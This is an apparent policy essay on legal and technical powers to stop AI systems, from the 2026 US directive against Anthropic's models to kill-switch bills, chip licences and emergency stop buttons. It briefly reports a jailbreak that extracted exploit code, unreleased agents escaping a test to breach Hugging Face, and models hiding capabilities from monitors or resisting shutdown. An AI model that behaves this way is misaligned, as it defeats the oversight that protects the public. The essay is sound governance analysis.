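In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected from its services, but denied that it had ever stopped or suspended services to the court. Both can be true, since disconnecting one official does not cut off the whole court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

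In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Government lawyers argued that the company might disable or alter its model during military operations if it thought the military was crossing its limits. Anthropic told the court that it could not shut off or change a model the military was already running.

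The court's supporters worried that an American company would obey its own government against a foreign customer, while the Defense Department worried that one would defy that government. In both cases the customer depended on a supplier whose decisions it could not control. Governments can control suppliers too, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed.

A government can escape this dependence by running a model on its own machines, where nobody outside can switch it off. But the supplier then can't see the model's errors or stop it when something goes wrong, so the government gives up the main benefits of supplier control. That may be sensible for an army with its own engineers, but a small public body is more likely to need the supplier's help.

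Such a body's contract could let the supplier stop the service without notice only when there is immediate danger, and require notice and time to move data in every other case. That would protect the body from a supplier acting on its own, but not from one that has to obey a sanctions order. It would therefore also need another supplier ready, preferably in a different country.

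## The case for public authorities

Suppose five rival companies run delivery robots in the same city. Each hosts its own copy of the same free model, so no provider can switch them all off. The model misreads a new kind of crossing, but any company that takes its robots off the street will lose customers to the other four. All five may therefore keep running robots that each would withdraw if its rivals did too. A regulator can solve this by ordering all five to withdraw their robots.

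A regulator also has to consider people the companies have little reason to consider. The pedestrian at the crossing buys nothing from them, so her safety matters to them mainly as a risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. A public body can weigh it directly against the needs of, say, patients waiting for medicine that the robots carry. If officials decide badly, legislators can question them, a court can overturn the order, and voters can remove the government, which they cannot do to a cloud company.

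People who hold this view can still let a pedestrian press an emergency stop button and let a provider withdraw its own service, but they reserve for public bodies the power to order everyone else to stop using a system. Governments already use such powers over other technologies. US officials grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 and suspended deepwater drilling in 2010.

The incident data that Perez analysed suggest that AI lacks an equivalent. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible and the harm was informational, economic or societal, the obstacle was mostly a lack of legal or institutional authority rather than of technical means. A regulator with the right to order a stop might have helped in those cases, where a stop button would have made little difference.

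### How the US government halted two models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

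At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

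An export control was a poor fit for this danger. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, the order would have cut off a Canadian hospital using Fable 5 to check its own software, but not an American criminal who knew the Amazon technique. The order removed whatever danger there was only because the company could not carry it out as written.

Anthropic complied but disputed the decision the same day. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company made several objections:

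- The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence.
- The technique had revealed a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models could find them too.
- If every developer had to recall a model over such a narrow flaw, the industry would have to halt almost all new releases.

The company accepted that government officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

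Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models, and all of them, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is strong evidence that the directive was unnecessary, but it comes from the company that lost business. Outsiders cannot compare it with the government's reasoning because, according to Perez, the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. A government that gives no reasons has a much weaker claim to be more accountable than a company.

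Anthropic and the government took about two weeks to reach a settlement. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

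Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Officials could sometimes restrict a model without an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that they also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed under protest, although according to Perez the arrangement rested only on voluntary agreements. An informal request is even harder to challenge than a secret directive, because a company that has agreed to it has no order to take to court.

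Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* treats the June directive as an escalation in the use of export controls, and advises AI developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If developers build these checks, the next order of this kind could be narrower. It would also be easier to issue, because officials could cut off foreign nationals without angering American customers.

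### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a power designed for stopping AI systems. Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" invoke an export law against Anthropic, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The bill, H.R. 9917, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security instead.

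The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers only the largest developers. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to train, at US cloud prices. The company must offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year.

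Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end all access to it, shut it down, and suspend a single account or pattern of use. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

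The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four things had happened outside testing:

- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator had not intended, and it killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
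- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Before issuing the order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, confirm that it had complied and, as far as practicable, tell users how the order affected them. The department would verify compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

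If a public authority stops or disables a model but preserves its weights, the evidence survives. Investigators can then find out why the model misbehaved, or the company can show that it did not. An order to wipe the model would destroy that evidence and would have no effect on copies that someone had already stolen.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

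The bill might not have covered either of the episodes that inspired it. In June, Amazon's researchers tricked a model into answering questions it should have refused. That flaw doesn't clearly match any of the four triggers, and the researchers found it by testing.

The July breach of Hugging Face is a closer fit, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it began during a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Lieu could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, and a legal dispute over that term could last weeks while the agents kept operating.

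The bill would probably not cover the free model in the example of the five robot companies either, because a developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from it. The Secretary could account for this when updating the definitions, since the bill lists how a company makes its weights available as a factor. But stopping the developer's own servers would not stop copies on other people's machines.

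In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where he will have more influence because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November.

### The British plan to shut down data centres

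In the UK Parliament, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system used in one. Computer Weekly reported that Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, backed the plan.

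The amendment set a high threshold. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise an important network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life. No one had to have been harmed yet, which was also true of most of the US bill's triggers. The US bill set a minimum size for the company, but the amendment did not.

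It also required more preparation from data centres, which would have to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the Secretary of State and hold regular emergency exercises. Within seven days of a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have to report the reasons to Parliament and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both Houses.

One weakness of the amendment was that it gave operators a right to apply to the High Court only when officials used enforcement powers against someone they suspected of breaking the regulations. The court could then cancel the requirements or order compensation. An operator that obeyed the original direction did not get this right and would probably have had to rely on the ordinary rules for challenging ministers in court.

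MPs debated the amendment on 16 June, four days after the US directive. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September and called them a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as responding that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere.

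The possibility that an AI agent is running abroad is a good objection to relying on a power to close data centres, but a weaker one to having it. Closing a data centre in Slough will not help if an agent is attacking a British hospital from a server in Texas, but it might if the server is in Slough.

The government chose a different power when it tabled an amendment on 19 October to help officials understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. She complains that Parliament had very little time to examine it. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the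 bill on 24 November (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

### Stop powers already in force

The European Union, South Korea and Vietnam have already legislated. Their laws give the decision to very different people.

| Law | Who acts | When | What they can or must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The deployer's human overseers | While a high-risk system is running | Interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure |
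| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer | It has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk | Suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A national market surveillance authority | It finds that a risky system breaks the rules | Require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, then restrict it if the operator fails to act |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | A general-purpose model breaks the rules or raises serious systemic concerns | Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it |
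| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A central government agency | There is urgent danger to someone's life or body | Request an emergency shutdown, which the company must carry out unless it has a good reason not to |
| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | The developer and provider, then the authorities | A serious incident occurs | The companies must fix, suspend or withdraw the system, and the authorities can require suspension or recall |

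Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check whether products on sale are safe. Under Article 79, they evaluate the system and, if they find a breach, give the operator at most 15 working days to correct the problem or withdraw the system. They impose restrictions themselves only if the operator fails to do so, and other EU countries and the Commission can object to those restrictions. This procedure would suit a biased recruitment tool, where a wrong decision could ruin a business and a few weeks' delay is tolerable, but it would be too slow for an agent that was breaking into a power company.

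Korea's power is much closer to an emergency stop. It requires urgent danger to a person, but no breach of the rules. It doesn't cover financial harm or damage to computers, so it might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Vietnam requires the companies that can act fastest to act first, with the authorities as a backup.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the nearest European equivalent to the power the US government improvised in June, and differs mostly in procedure. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and by early December it had not announced any decision to restrict a model. Four months is too short to tell whether it is reluctant to do so or has simply seen no need.

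Laws like these are uncommon. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specifies how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve or when operation may resume. He finds that US state laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose risks but do not give anyone the power to interrupt a system. President Trump's June 2026 executive order does not specify who may order a halt either.

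### What police and firefighters may do to a robotaxi

Officials on the street need to stop one vehicle within seconds, and a national regulator is no use to them.

In April 2022, police in San Francisco pulled over an empty self-driving Cruise car that was driving at night without headlights. An officer tried the door and turned back towards his patrol car. The car then drove off across the junction and stopped further down the road with its hazard lights on. Cruise said the car had yielded to the police and then moved to a safer place to stop, as the company intended.

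The officer had the legal right to stop the car but no practical way of keeping it there. A human driver would have understood that he had not finished. In January 2023, firefighters at a fire in the city could not stop a Cruise car that was approaching their hoses until one of them smashed its front window.

California has since given emergency services better options. Since July 2026, companies that run driverless cars there must staff an emergency phone line and fit each car with a two-way voice link, so that an officer beside the car can talk to a person. They must answer within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also send an electronic order to clear an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the company, since there is no driver to ticket.

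Under most of these powers, authorities give the order and the company stops the system. This is often better for everyone, because a remote operator can move a car out of a fire engine's way, whereas cutting its power would leave it there. But 30 seconds is too long to wait if the car is rolling towards a hose, and the disaster the firefighters are responding to may also cut the phone line. State regulators also want responders to have access to a manual override, so they could move a stranded car without waiting for the company.

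The rules are right to let only emergency officials clear an area of robotaxis. If anyone could do so by calling a hotline, pranksters could clear a whole district. A passer-by who sees a car about to hit someone needs a much smaller power, to stop that one car, but California's rules for emergency services don't give it to her.

California's motor vehicle department can also take a company's whole fleet off the road. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology, and said Cruise had at first not shown it the part of the video where the car dragged her.

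No pedestrian or customer could have stopped every Cruise car in the state. But the regulator relied on the company for evidence, and might have acted sooner if it had seen the full video.

### Chips that stop unless someone renews their licence

A regulator's shutdown order works only if somebody obeys it. A company may refuse, operate in secret or be in a country where the order has no legal force. Some researchers therefore propose building a shutdown mechanism into the chips that run large AI models.

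In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), researchers at the think tank RAND describe a version called offline licensing. Each chip would need a renewable licence, and it would work roughly like this:

1. The licensing body issues a digital licence for one particular chip, covering a fixed period or a fixed amount of computation.
2. The chip checks the licence's digital signature, which shows that it is genuine.
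3. The chip counts down the time or computation as it runs.
4. The owner gets a new licence before the old one runs out. The chip does not need an internet connection, because the owner can load the licence from a file.
5. If no new licence arrives, the chip slows down sharply or stops working.

In the terms used here, a lapsed licence disables the chip. It deletes nothing, and a new licence restores it.

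Expiring licences are attractive because the regulator doesn't have to find the chip or send it a command. Suppose smugglers take a thousand chips to a hidden data centre. An ordinary remote switch would fail if the smugglers disconnected the chips from the internet, but the licences would still run out. This threat might also make smuggling less profitable. No AI law that Perez examined covers the processors a system runs on, so licences would fill a gap.

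Expiring chip licences would be a slow way to deal with an emergency. If licences lasted 30 days and a regulator decided to stop a system at a random point in that period, the chips would take 15 days on average to stop. Daily licences would cut the average wait to 12 hours, but a failure at the licensing body could then disable hospitals and banks by the next morning. Withholding a licence could also stop harmless programs, because it is hard to determine from the chip whether it is running a dangerous agent or a cancer-screening program.

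Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, rejects the idea. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a permanent switch outside the owner's control would be a vulnerability that hostile actors could exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He distinguished it from features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, which the owner chooses to use.

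Nvidia has a commercial interest here, since foreign customers will hesitate to buy chips that the US government can turn off. Its statement came days after Chinese officials had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China. But the customers' worry is reasonable. A foreign hospital that buys a chip with a US-controlled licence is like a borrower whose lender can disable her car, except that the borrower can sue the lender in her own country.

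A narrower scheme would be easier to defend. Licences could apply only to very large clusters and last for months, and a lapsed licence could slow the chips down instead of stopping them. Several countries could share control of renewals, so that no single government could cut off another country's hospitals. Such licences would help against smuggling and long-running secret projects, but would do almost nothing about an agent that is misbehaving today.

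### The fear of political abuse

A government might switch off technology for its own reasons, such as disliking how a chatbot answers questions about an election or wanting to punish a company that refused it a favour. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warns that the US bill would let the government shut down AI technology on a whim.

The June directive shows why this fear is hard to dismiss. When the government issued it, the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of the company's models. The directive may have been unrelated to that dispute, but because the government did not publish its reasons, outsiders cannot rule out a connection.

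Compared with that directive, the Kill Switch Act would make it much harder for an official to act on a whim. The Secretary would need a recognised incident to issue an order, and would have to keep the order proportionate and explain it to Congress. The company could challenge the order in court, which it could hardly do with an informal request.

Some of these protections are weaker than they appear. The officials whom the Secretary must consult serve the same president, and the Secretary would hear the first appeal against the Secretary's own order. The fourth trigger is also very broad. Large models are used so widely that one of them has probably pursued an unintended goal somewhere this week, even if it was as minor as booking the wrong hotel and concealing it. A hostile official could therefore easily find an incident to cite. Requiring serious harm, or a credible threat of it, would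 make that trigger much harder to abuse.

The British amendment had a better threshold and brought in the legislature sooner. A minister who had to defend a shutdown in Parliament within days would probably hesitate to order one on weak grounds. But a governing party with a large majority can win almost any debate, so the more important protection is a court that can see the evidence and suspend the order.

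Foreign users cannot vote out a government whose decision takes an AI system away from them. During the June debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked how the UK government would keep foreign interests from derailing its digital plans. She cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 from foreign nationals four days earlier, when another government's decision had cut off British users.

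The argument from accountability therefore applies only within a country's borders, because a public authority answers to its own citizens. An order that affects the whole world needs some further check. The simplest would be to limit emergency orders to dangers that exist wherever the model runs, and to share the evidence with allied governments. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so it could have given an informed second opinion.

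### Orders that come too late or rest on poor information

Officials usually learn about a problem after the company does. Until OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, no regulator could have known which company to order to stop. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so a report might not have arrived until early August.

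An authority that acts quickly has less time to investigate. The US government acted within three days of Fable 5's release, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the government misjudged the danger. The EU's procedure under Article 79 gives officials time to get their facts right, but an agent can do a great deal of damage in 15 working days.

One solution is to prepare for shutdowns in advance. The British amendment's drills and secure lines would have taught data centre staff how to carry out a genuine order. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to build shutdown mechanisms before they were needed. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each point where someone could do so, along with emergency authority over the infrastructure it runs on. Officials could then turn to a cloud company if the developer refused to act.

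Better information would also help officials decide when to halt a system. Perez would give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a halt depends. The inspection power the British government proposed in October has a similar purpose. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan the same day. Amodei intended the plan to help pace the development of new models, but evaluators who already knew a company's systems could also tell a regulator within hours whether an alarm was serious.

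When officials must act before they know enough, their first order should be narrow and short-lived. In June, the government could have asked Anthropic to block the reported technique within a few days, keeping a full withdrawal in reserve. If it believed the danger was too great to wait, it could have ordered a withdrawal that would lapse after a week unless officials published a technical finding. Neither the US bill nor the British amendment makes orders expire in this way, so a mistaken order under either would stay in force until somebody persuaded the government or a court to lift it.

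## Which does more harm: needless stops or missing ones?

If more people are allowed to stop a system, they will stop it needlessly more often, but they will also leave a dangerous system running less often. When anyone can halt a machine safely and restart it quickly, the evidence suggests that missing stops do far more harm than needless ones. But if people depend on the machine to keep running, stopping it can do more harm than the danger that prompted the stop.

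Most of this evidence comes from escalators and railways, where the public has long had stop buttons and alarms. AI systems have a much shorter record.

### How sure someone should be before pressing

Suppose a pedestrian sees a delivery robot rolling towards a child and thinks it may not brake. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Pressing the stop button prevents a harm H if the danger is real, but causes a harm C if the stop is needless.

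On average, pressing the button averts pH of harm and wastes (1 − p)C. It is worth pressing when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + H)

Say a late parcel costs $5 and an injury to the child would cost $50,000. She should press the button if the chance of injury is above 5 / 50,005, or about 1 in 10,000, so she should press it even if she is almost certain that the robot will brake.

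Suppose an AI agent dispatches a city's ambulances, and a hospital porter suspects that it is sending them to the wrong addresses. Stopping it would force the staff to dispatch by telephone. If a needless stop would do $300,000 of harm through slower responses, and stopping a real fault would avert $700,000 of harm, then stopping the agent is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 30%. The porter's hunch is probably not enough, and someone should check a few addresses first.

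H is the harm that the stop averts, which may be less than the harm people fear. If the robot is already too close to stop in time, pressing the button averts nothing, so H is zero. The rule also assumes that the person pressing the button cares about both kinds of harm, although she may suffer neither. The shop pays for the late parcel, and a prankster may enjoy causing the delay.

### What happens when many people can press

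Suppose 1,000 people pass the robot each day, and each has a 0.001 chance of pressing its button needlessly. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Somebody therefore stops the robot needlessly on about 63% of days.

Real danger usually has fewer witnesses, and many of them hesitate. If 20 people see the robot threaten a child and each has a 5% chance of pressing the button, there is a 64% chance that someone presses it.

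The shop could try to prevent pranks by requiring two people to press.

| Rule | Chance of a needless stop on a given day | Chance of a stop when the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| One person is enough | 63% | 64% |
| Two people must press | 26% | 26% |

Requiring two people lowers the chance of a needless stop and the chance of a needed one by about the same amount, but missing a real danger costs far more than stopping needlessly. Suppose a real danger arises once every 1,000 days. Over that time, the two-person rule would prevent needless stops on about 368 days and save the shop $1,840. It would also raise the chance of missing the one real danger by about 38 percentage points, at an expected cost of nearly $18,900. The rule would save money overall only if each needless stop cost more than about $51.

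Making people more willing to press the button has the opposite effect. If a publicity campaign doubled each witness's chance of acting, someone would stop the robot in 88% of real dangers. If the campaign also doubled the pranks, someone would stop it needlessly on 86% of days. For a robot that delivers parcels, the protection is still worth the needless stops.

### The unilateralist's curse

People can stop a system too often even if they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group in which each member can take an action that affects the others. If each member relies on their own judgement, the group will take the action more often than it should, even if every member wants what is best for everyone, because only one of them has to decide to act.

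*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the person who stops a harmless system is likely to be the one who most overestimated its danger.

The unilateralist's curse is a bigger problem for powerful institutions than for pedestrians, because the institutions' needless stops do more harm. Suppose a model is safe, but a provider, a cloud firm, a marketplace and two regulators can each shut it down. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the model is dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will shut it down.

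Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, lists several ways to follow it, such as deciding as a group, talking to the others first or deferring to their views. The five institutions could do any of these if they had a few days. On the pavement, deferring to other people may be a disaster, since they may be standing still only because everyone else is.

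*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that the historical record does not support its principle. This objection is a reason not to apply the principle to every kind of decision, but it matters less for stop buttons, because an operator can count the needless stops and see whether there are too many.

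### When people do not decide independently

These calculations assume that each person decides independently, but witnesses watch one another. If the 20 people around the robot followed each other so closely that either all of them acted or none did, the chance that anyone pressed the button would fall from 64% to 5%, and a bigger crowd would not raise it.

People can also make the same mistake because they have seen the same thing. At Clapham Common station on the London Underground, a recorded message telling everyone to leave plays only after people set off fire alarms at two help points. In May 2023, passengers on a smoky platform set off two, and the message played. Firefighters found no evidence of a fire, according to *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch.

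Requiring two people to agree on a stop can prevent a lone prankster from causing one, but it doesn't help when everybody sees the same misleading sign of danger. RAIB cites research on crowds, which found that frightened people in a packed space can alarm others who would otherwise have seen no danger. The alarm may continue until someone credible, such as a driver, explains what is happening.

A second opinion is more useful if it comes from someone with different evidence. If a pedestrian is worried about the delivery robot, an engineer looking at its sensor data would be a better check than another pedestrian on the same corner. Two AI monitors built on the same model might be a poor check on each other because they may miss the same problems.

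### The escalator button that nobody pressed

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston. The steps caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. Braddish reports in *Escalator accident* that more than a dozen people walked past.

The escalator had a marked stop button that anyone was allowed to press. Perez reports that two people briefly pulled at McCluskey and moved on, and that the first call for help came after about 20 minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) staff took more than 22 minutes to reach McCluskey, who died ten days later.

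A needless stop at that hour would have done almost no harm, because there were few other riders to throw off balance. Almost any sign of trouble would therefore have justified pressing the button, and the passers-by had the right and the means to press it.

We don't know why they didn't. The two who pulled at him evidently wanted to help, so they may not have noticed the button or thought of it. People often intervene when they can see how. In CCTV research by Richard Philpot and colleagues, which Perez cites, at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. But those bystanders faced a more familiar task, since most people understand how to separate two men who are fighting and few have ever stopped an escalator.

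After McCluskey's death, the MBTA ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. Another rider pressed the button, and the woman escaped with a hand injury, according to Elevator World (2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes.

The campaign may have saved her life, but we can't prove that from one accident. Local people had also learned about the button from news reports of the first death, and the rider who pressed it was just ahead of her, according to WHDH (2026). Still, publicity costs little, and the advice is easy to follow. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) tells riders to note where the buttons are before they step on, and to press one and call 911 in an emergency.

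Some operators have worried more about needless stops. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the emergency stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator, according to Perez. The fear was reasonable, because an emergency stop is abrupt. For ordinary stops, Washington's escalators slowed gently over up to 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). If the emergency button also stopped them gently, pranks would be less dangerous, but the escalator would pull at trapped clothing for a moment longer.

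Training doesn't reliably prevent hesitation either. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing if their approach is unstable, for example because the plane is too fast. Perez cites research for the Flight Safety Foundation which found that they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Unlike the riders at Davis station, pilots have practised the manoeuvre and are obliged to carry it out.

### What needless train alarms cost

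British train operators count their needless alarms, so they can show what happens when thousands of strangers can stop a machine.

| Operator and period | Alarms | Total delay | Average delay per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Anglia, 2018 | 219 needless | about 4,100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Greater Anglia, 1 April to 4 September 2021 | 89 of all kinds | 1,032 minutes | 12 minutes |
| South Western Railway, December 2021 to May 2022 | 176 needless | 1,825 minutes | 10 minutes |

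The 2018 figures come from Gazette (2019), the 2021 figures from East Anglian Daily Times, and the South Western figures from Rail Business Daily. Nine trains were also cancelled in each of the two later periods. The figures do not show that misuse is falling, because the periods differ in length and far fewer people travelled during the pandemic.

*Warning from Greater Anglia about emergency cord pulling* (Holden, 2019) describes all 219 alarms in 2018 as malicious. That seems too harsh, since Greater Anglia's head of safety said some recent alarms came from people who had fallen asleep and missed their stop. The Guildford Dragon reports that people on South Western trains pulled the alarm because they had left luggage on a platform or dropped a phone out of a window. Another passenger pulled it because they were worried about an unattended bag, which delayed the train by 17 minutes. The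 operator counts that as improper use, but a passenger who thinks a bag might contain a bomb has a fair argument for pulling the alarm under the threshold rule.

Suppose each delayed train carries 200 people and an hour of a passenger's time is worth £10. The average needless alarm in 2018 then cost about £630. If an alarm could save a life, and we value that life at £2 million, then under the rule a passenger should pull it whenever the chance that someone will otherwise die is above about 1 in 3,200.

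The operators could reduce needless alarms without discouraging necessary ones by offering other ways to get help. In the 2021 figures, 13% of the alarms came from passengers who wanted help. South Western asks people in less urgent trouble to speak to the guard, wait for the next station or text the police. A delivery robot could have a "call the operator" button beside the red stop button, so people could report a scratched wheel without stopping the robot.

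Needless stops by governments can do far more harm. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court objected that officials had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. Perez cites Amanda Hale's estimates that the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs and that deepwater permits fell by about 71%. But nobody knows whether the halt prevented another blowout. Unlike a train operator, who can walk through the carriage and find that nothing is wrong, a regulator that has stopped a whole industry may never learn whether it needed to.

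### Why Tube alarms do not stop trains between stations

A stop is most likely to do harm when people are inside the machine. In July 2019 a train carrying 500 to 600 people was stranded at North Pole Junction in west London. Conditions on board got worse, and about 30 passengers opened the doors and climbed down onto tracks that were still electrically live and open to other trains. A controlled evacuation did not begin for more than an hour and a half, according to RAIB's *Passengers self-detraining at North Pole Junction*.

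The designers of London Underground's Northern line trains allowed for this danger. If a passenger pulls the alarm while any part of the train is at a platform, the emergency brake comes on automatically. Otherwise the alarm alerts the driver, who continues to the next station, where staff can help. Between stations, a passenger can therefore raise the alarm but not stop the train, much like a worker at a Californian refinery.

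The arrangement is weakest when a train is just leaving a station. On 25 August 2013, passengers on a train leaving Holland Park smelled burning and saw smoke. Someone pulled the alarm, and the train stopped partly in the tunnel. The driver took about four minutes to open the doors still at the platform. By then around 13 people, including children, had climbed out through the doors at the ends of the carriages, according to the official summary reproduced in *Monday Accident & Lessons Learned* (Paradies, 2014).

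The smoke came from an overheating motor. *Investigators Recommend Changes After Holland Park Evacuation* (Thornley, 2014) reports that the passengers were at virtually no risk from fire but could have fallen and hurt themselves as they climbed out. Nobody was hurt, according to BBC News' *'Potential for injuries' in Tube evacuation*.

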